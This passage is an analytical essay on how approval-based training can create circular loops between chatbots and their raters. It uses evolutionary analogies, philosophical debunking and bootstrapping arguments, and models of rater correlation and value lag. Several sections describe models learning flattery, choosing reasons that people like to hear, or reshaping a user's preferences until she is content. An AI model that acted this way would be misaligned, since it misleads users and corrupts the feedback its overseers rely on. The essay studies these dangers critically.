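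A few models also serve almost everyone, which resembles the bottleneck of five animals. The comparison is imperfect because one model can produce many opinions, while one gene copy is a single variant, so what matters is how many opinions the model actually produces. Using several models adds less diversity than using the same number of independent sources would. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) cites a study in which three leading models forecast the answers to 568 questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.77. If each pair of models has that correlation, averaging the three forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would. The models' errors about values may be more or less correlated than their forecasting errors.

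The same work compares AI and its researchers to a parasite and its host, since each changes the conditions under which the other succeeds. This fits the part of the loop in which researchers decide which designs survive while AI tools influence the researchers. But a host and a parasite keep changing because each undoes the other's advantage, whereas the work predicts that researchers may converge on designs that AI systems evaluate well. That seems more like a mating preference and an ornament that strengthen each other.

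Unlike natural selection, developers can look ahead, which makes them more like animal breeders. They can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or add reference data to stop an opinion from disappearing. But a breeder is not part of the herd, whereas a developer who keeps whichever version users like best leaves the choice to users, who are part of the feedback loop.

Finally, a model doesn't die from having a wrong value. It can be retired, but OpenAI cited low usage when it retired GPT-4o, and usage is another form of approval. *Cognition spaces* (2026) observes that for most of history ideas could exist only in human minds and institutions, which tied their spread to human interests and abilities. An idea that ruined everyone who held it risked disappearing with them, but a model can keep recommending such an idea for as long as people like to hear it.

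### Which process each loop resembles

| Kind of loop | Closest biological or cultural process | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the model's answers | Spread of milk digestion | A fact outside the loop |
| Users with fixed tastes pick among outputs | Animal breeding | The users' tastes |
| Raters and the model move toward each other, and raters keep every shift | A stable line of equilibria | Where each side starts and how fast it changes |
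| Users' tastes follow the outputs they pick from | Runaway selection | The same, but the result is more extreme |
| Models train on text that nobody judged | Iterated learning and genetic drift | The models' own leanings, and chance |

The fourth comparison needs a qualification, because mutation keeps supplying new variation, so tails can grow longer than any in the original population. Curation only selects among outputs that the first model could already produce, and it ends when one of them has replaced the others. Roe and colleagues came closer to a true runaway when they repeatedly trained models to prefer the latest version's answers, since a planted trait could grow stronger than in any of the examples.

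Flattery belongs in the second row if users' liking for it is fixed, and in the fourth if being flattered makes them want more of it. Whether it does is still untested.

The lock-in hypothesis, in which users count the same observations repeatedly, has no close counterpart in biology. A gene can become common by chance, but it doesn't become harder to replace just because earlier generations carried it.

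Actual training combines several of these processes. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine some of them in a simple model of human cognition, data quality and AI capability. In their simulation, growing reliance on AI could tip the system into a lasting state with little diversity. The simulation shows that this could happen, but not how much reliance it would take among real people.

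Machines can also add to human culture in a way that is more like the spread of milk digestion than a runaway process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Players could judge such moves by whether they helped to win, regardless of what they had thought of them before. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people learned problem-solving strategies that a machine had discovered and passed them on to others. The strategies lasted if people could learn them and see that they worked. Advice about promises is easy enough to learn, but its results may take years to appear, and people who like the advice may not realize that following it lost them friends.

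## When circular approval undermines the values it produces

Evolutionary biology explains where some human values came from. Philosophers have asked whether learning that history should make people trust those values less. The two best-known arguments for trusting them less are both from 2006. With some changes, they also apply to values that a model learned from raters it had influenced.

### Evolution as a cause of moral beliefs

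Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgments that recur across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should help those who have helped us. Creatures with these leanings left more descendants than they would have with the opposite leanings. If people had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill other males' cubs, our considered views about killing infants would probably be different.

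The argument's target is realism about value, which Kahane calls objectivism. Realists have to say how moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes relate to natural selection, and they have two options:

- There is no relation. Selection then pushed people's values around as wind and tide push a boat. A drifting boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, so most of our values are probably wrong.
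- Selection favoured people who could recognize the truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and it competes with a simpler one: parents who valued their children protected them, and so left more descendants, whether or not children really are valuable. Street argues that the simpler hypothesis is also clearer and explains more.

A realist might answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that reflection only tests some values against others. If all their values came from a process that doesn't track the truth, so did the values they use for the testing.

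Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), makes a related argument with an imaginary pill. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes exactly this belief. Napoleon did lose, but you should suspend judgment until you find other evidence. Joyce thinks evolution resembles the pill, because it would have given people a sense of moral obligation whether or not they had any obligations. He concludes that moral beliefs lack justification. Street concludes instead that realism is false, so any justification for people's values must come from something other than facts independent of what people value.

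### From natural selection to raters' approval

Street writes that the same dilemma could be built around any cause of our values that meets two conditions. The cause's influence must be extensive enough that most of the resulting values would be in doubt if it did not track the truth. There must also be a better explanation of that influence than that it tracks the truth.

In a feedback loop, the cause is a model's influence on its raters. Suppose that 95 percent of raters approve of a model's advice about promises. The company that built the model might say this is because raters recognize good advice. A rival explanation is that the raters learned what good advice sounds like from earlier versions of the model. This explanation needs no assumption about whether promises bind, so if it explained all of the approval, it would undermine the company's claim in the same way that the simpler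 evolutionary hypothesis undermines realism.

The model's influence on raters will usually explain only some of their approval, so the second condition is a matter of degree. Suppose that an unaided rater approves of the advice 70 percent of the time if it is right and 40 percent of the time if it is wrong. One approval is then 1.75 times as likely if the advice is right, and ten approvals in a row are about 270 times as likely. Now suppose that each rater has a 50 percent chance of repeating the model's verdict, which always favours its advice. The chances of approval rise to 85 percent and 70 percent, and ten approvals in a row are only about 7 times as likely if the advice is right. If every rater repeats the model's verdict, their approval is no evidence that the advice is right.

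### How many independent raters there are

That calculation assumes that each rater is influenced separately. Raters who all use the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens their combined evidence further. If n raters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent raters:

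effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about five.

| Raters | No correlation | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 5.0 |

Hiring more raters soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The usual way of estimating uncertainty misses errors that raters share, because it measures how much they disagree and a shared error shifts all their ratings in the same direction. Suppose each rater is typically off by 10 points on the 100-point scale of strictness about promises. The average of 100 raters is then typically off by 1 point if their errors are independent, but by 4.6 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.2. In the correlated case, a developer who estimates the error from the raters' disagreement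 will get 0.9 points.

The formula uses the correlation between raters' errors, not between their opinions. Raters who agree because they are all correct have no shared error. To measure the correlation, someone must know the right answers, as the researchers who compared three models' forecasts did. Nobody has an answer key for moral questions, so the figure of 0.2 is only an illustration.

### A gauge that confirms itself

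Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone uses a source's own reports to confirm that the source is reliable. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* describes the standard example, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. A driver named Roxanne doesn't know whether her fuel gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked it against anything else, such as a dipstick.

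Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it. If the gauge happens to work, each of Roxanne's steps seems to pass this test. Stewart Cohen, who described a related problem in 2002, argues that the trouble extends to any theory on which people can have justified beliefs from a source before they have any justification for thinking the source reliable.

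Briesen defends the view that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable method, since a driver with a broken gauge could compile the same perfect record. Jonathan Weisberg thinks the fault is in Roxanne's last step. He proposes a rule against feedback, roughly that conclusions drawn from some data can't support a further claim that the data wouldn't support without them. Gauge readings alone are no evidence that the gauge works, so under this rule the conclusions Roxanne draws from them can't support that claim either.

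A developer who checks a model against raters is better off than Roxanne, because raters can disagree with the model. But raters whom the model has influenced are like a dipstick with some marks copied from the gauge it is meant to check. They would still catch a gross fault, but they would miss any error they had picked up from the model.

Even so, people can disagree about whether checking with such raters is reliable, because any method can be described in many ways. Recognizing a maple tree through an office window sounds reliable when described as using good eyesight, but unreliable when described as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. Similarly, "asking experienced raters" and "asking people whom the model has taught" could describe the same procedure. Settling the disagreement means finding out how often the procedure approves of bad advice, which for advice about promises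 again requires an answer key.

### Acceptance that power has produced

Political philosophers face a similar circle when people support a government that taught them to support it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams discusses societies in which a weaker group accepts a story that justifies a stronger group's power over it. He argues that if the stronger group's power caused this acceptance, the acceptance doesn't make the arrangement legitimate.

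Williams knew that this principle needed a limit, because teachers also have power over pupils and cause many of their beliefs. He therefore proposed asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. He imagines members of the weaker group reasoning roughly as follows:

1. We think the system is just only because powerful instructors trained us to think so.
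2. The instructors have the authority to teach this only if the system is just.
3. They would have taught it even if it were false, because they benefit from it or because someone trained them too.

School mathematics survives this kind of reflection. Nobody has an obvious motive to teach false arithmetic, and pupils learn to check sums for themselves.

A chatbot's user could reason in a similar way: "I trust its moral advice partly because I picked up my standards from it. Its makers trust it because people like me approve. And training on approval would have produced advice we like whether or not it was good." How damaging this is depends on what other reasons the user has for trusting the advice. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) quotes a passage in which Williams makes it a condition that someone's power be the "sole reason" for accepting a moral claim. A user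 who has seen a broken promise hurt a friend has a reason besides the chatbot's influence to accept that promises should be kept.

Aytac reads the principle as a rule against circular reasoning and argues that breaking it doesn't always involve domination. People may accept a government's justification because its power over others has become part of their identity. Their reasoning is circular, but nobody has coerced them. The distinction is useful for chatbots because most people consult them freely, and a critic can say that users' approval is weak evidence without showing that anyone is oppressing them.

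### What remains of the original evidence

A defender of approval-trained values can point out that a worthless confirmation doesn't cancel a good one. If a mechanic tested Roxanne's gauge before she bought the car, that test is still evidence that the gauge works. If 100 people approved of a model's advice before any chatbot had influenced them, and 900 approved later only because one had, it makes sense to ignore only the later 900. Even above the trust threshold in the lock-in equations, where users' confidence grows without limit, the observations that started the process were real.

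However, this reply applies only to values that the original evidence supported, and the loop may have produced different ones. In the earlier calculation, raters started at 60 on the strictness scale and ended at 65. If the original estimate of 60 came from 100 independent raters, its typical error is 1 point, so a true value of 65 would be very surprising and the surviving evidence counts against the new value. If the original raters' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the typical error is 4.6 points, and 65 is quite possible, but only because the original evidence was weak.

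The reply also requires a record of which judgments came first. A developer who keeps only the latest round of preference data can't separate the 100 from the 900.

### Influence through good reasons

A chatbot can also improve raters' judgment, as the accurate algorithm improved people's estimates of moving dots. For example, it might tell a rater that a brother who is counting on his sister will turn down other offers of help. The rater's later approval is then better evidence than her earlier approval, even though the model caused the change. Williams likewise doubts that anyone can neatly separate the force of reasons from the power of persuasion, and describes much successful education as a benign kind of seduction.

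Researchers can test whether a model persuades by good reasons by having it argue both sides equally hard. Good reasons should favour the better side, so a model that persuades equally well in both directions is probably relying on something else. Teng's chatbot moved people toward strictness or leniency depending on their first rating, which suggests that its success didn't depend much on which judgment was right. But it argued about different acts with different people, and in a hard case the two sides may have equally good reasons.

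Even a model that gives only good reasons can mislead by choosing among them, and training on approval rewards the reasons people like to hear. Everything a chatbot tells the sister about rest, friendship and the price of the ticket could be true, but if it leaves out her brother, she could still come away with a worse view of her promise.

### If attitudes help to make values right

As Kahane noted, debunking arguments tacitly assume objectivism, so they have less force on views that make what is right depend on people's attitudes. Street gives a form of constructivism as an example. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has one would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by testing all her value judgments against one another and against the facts. People can still be wrong, since someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse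 treatment is mistaken if that judgment wouldn't survive the test.

The attitudes people start from have causes, but on this view those causes don't disqualify them. Evolution gave people a horror of broken bones, and broken bones are bad because that horror holds up when people examine it in light of their other attitudes. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot has made the sister stricter about promises, her stricter attitude is now one of those she reasons from, and it may help make it true that she ought to help her brother move.

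Constructivism still doesn't make a thumbs-up authoritative. It bases reasons on attitudes that have survived scrutiny, while a rating usually records an unexamined reaction. It also bases the sister's reasons on her own attitudes, but the model learned from other people's. One of her attitudes may be that she doesn't want a product trained to please people to decide what she owes her family. If so, the question Williams proposed is part of her own scrutiny, and a view she got from the chatbot could fail by her own standards.

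Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) offers a reason to discount some attitudes. In the fable of the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to the available options through a process that the person neither chose nor noticed. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and with learning from experience. People who have adapted this way may be content, but their contentment doesn't justify the limits they adapted to. The same could be said of users in the curation loop whose tastes drift until they are satisfied with the only advice the model still gives.

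Elster also notes that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, whereas what people have learned tends to last. A developer could apply this to advice that a model no longer gives by showing it to users again for a few months. If they came to like it again, they had probably never considered and rejected it. If they still disliked it, they might have learned something or got used to the alternative.

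### Circles in human moral learning

Children learn their values from their parents and later use those values to judge their parents. Nobody can avoid this kind of circularity entirely, because people can only test some of their values by using other values, as Street argues about reflection. If circularity alone undermined a value, people would have no justified values for a model to learn.

Circles of approval differ, however, in how much correction they receive from outside. Historically, people learned from families, religions and countries that disagreed with one another, and survival sometimes acted as an outside check. Williams observes that people's impulse to question how their society justifies itself often comes from outside that society. A chatbot used in most countries could leave fewer outsiders who think differently enough to provide that impulse.

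The more independent people's judgments are, the more independence they lose by sharing a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot adds 0.1 to the correlation between 100 people's errors. If the correlation was 0.01, the effective number of independent judgments falls from 50 to about 8. If it was already 0.2, the number falls only from 4.8 to 3.3. Street's argument implies that any errors about subjects like the special claims of one's own children are already highly correlated, because all humans share an evolutionary history. The loop would do more harm on questions where societies reached their views separately, which may include how strictly a small promise binds.

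### Whether another start would have led elsewhere

We can't directly test whether approval tracks moral truth, because we can't change what is right and see whether raters notice. But developers could run several copies of a feedback loop, each with its own group of users, that start out differing only in something irrelevant to what is right, such as an accidental slant in the first model. If the copies end up with conflicting values and equal confidence, that confidence is weak evidence that any of them is right.

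Suppose half of the copies end up 95 percent sure that the sister may go to the concert, and half end up 95 percent sure that she may not. If the question has one right answer, only half of the copies are right, so they are 95 percent confident but only 50 percent accurate. If the copies were split equally among more than two incompatible answers, their accuracy would be even lower.

A loop's result can be informative even if it still depends partly on the model's starting value. In the calculation where raters and the model move toward each other, models that start at 90 and 30 lead to final values of 65 and 55. The loop removes five-sixths of the initial difference, but a developer should still treat the final value as uncertain by at least 5 points in either direction.

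Failing this test doesn't show which of the copies is wrong. It also doesn't settle the matter for someone who has her own reasons, since she can assess the arguments whatever her chatbot's history. And some questions have several good answers. Two countries with different starting points could end up driving on opposite sides of the road, equally confident and neither mistaken. If constructivism is correct, two groups with different attitudes might also disagree about promises without either being wrong.

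A loop can pass the test without tracking anything. All the copies might learn to flatter because all users like flattery, or they might inherit a bias that every group of raters shares. A developer can also guarantee a pass by adding enough of the same reference data to every copy. In the example with two kinds of advice, this produced the same even split for users with opposite tastes.

Developers could learn more by also running the loop on questions whose answers they can look up or change, such as how often people in a particular town find other help on moving day. If the loop tracks the facts, it should produce different answers for towns where the facts differ, and the same answer for any one town whichever model it started with. Success would show that raters can correct the model about facts, but they might still fail to correct it about obligations, where mistakes are harder to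 notice.

### Serving old preferences or new ones

A developer who finds that a model has changed its users' values must decide which values the next version should serve. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

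They compare several rules for choosing which preferences to serve, including these four:

| Preferences that count | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Those people start with | The system resists later changes of mind |
| Those people have at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those people end up with | Any influence is acceptable if people approve of it afterward |
| All those people could come to have | The system may have to do nothing |

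Even the first rule doesn't prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate and keep encouraging him to stay in it.

The last rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows the system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This would permit a tutor whose lessons the pupil values both before and after taking them. But if the earlier and later versions of a person disagree sharply, as Bob's do about conspiracy theories, doing nothing may be the only option.

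Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, calculated what it could cost to keep people close to their past values. In their equations, each person has a personal assistant that gradually learns the person's values and pulls the person back toward what it has learned. Meanwhile, the values that work best in society keep changing. If they change at a constant speed, people end up behind by

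lag = speed of change × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates, and w is how fast people learn from the world around them.

Suppose that moving companies become cheaper, so that cancelling on a brother does less harm, and the most useful level of strictness about such promises falls by 0.1 points per step. If w is 0.05, people without an assistant lag that level by 2 points. People with an assistant lag by 4 points when α and λ are both 0.1, the default values in the paper's simulations, and by 10 points if α rises to 0.4. The lag is smaller if the assistant updates faster, and is 2.5 points with λ at 0.4 and α at 0.1.

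People might not notice that the assistant is out of date, because they judge it by how well it matches them, and they are out of date too. With λ at 0.1, the assistant's values are only 1 point from the person's own, whether the person is 4 points behind the world or 10. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also consider a society whose institutions follow public opinion, where assistants slow social change itself. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn from the world, norms change at half their usual speed, and at a third of their usual speed with assistants whose α and λ are equal.

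In the basic equations, the assistants delay change but don't prevent it. After a single sudden shift, everyone eventually catches up as long as the assistants keep learning. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that society is moving in the right direction. They acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, since strong attachment to past values could protect people if, for example, a society began to abandon human rights. In their equations, that protection would appear as a failure to adapt.

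One proposal is to weaken an assistant's influence whenever the person's values fit the world badly, then restore it once the person has adapted. A real assistant would need a measurable proxy for how well values fit. For moral change, choosing that proxy means deciding in advance which changes are improvements. A written constitution requires the same decision. In one extension of the equations, values set by the developer drew separate communities toward a common standard, even when people had little influence on one another.

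A developer might do better to use people's earlier attitudes as a comparison than as a target. Suppose that strictness about promises was 60 in records from before chatbots and is 65 now. Instead of training toward either number, the developer could show people the best arguments for both positions, explain how a chatbot may have changed their views, and let them discuss the question without a chatbot. If most of them still chose 65, the change would pass the test Williams proposed. If they returned to 60, the change had probably come from the model's influence rather than from good reasons. The explanation would need care, because people who learn that a chatbot has influenced them may reject a view for that reason alone, even if the chatbot's advice was good.
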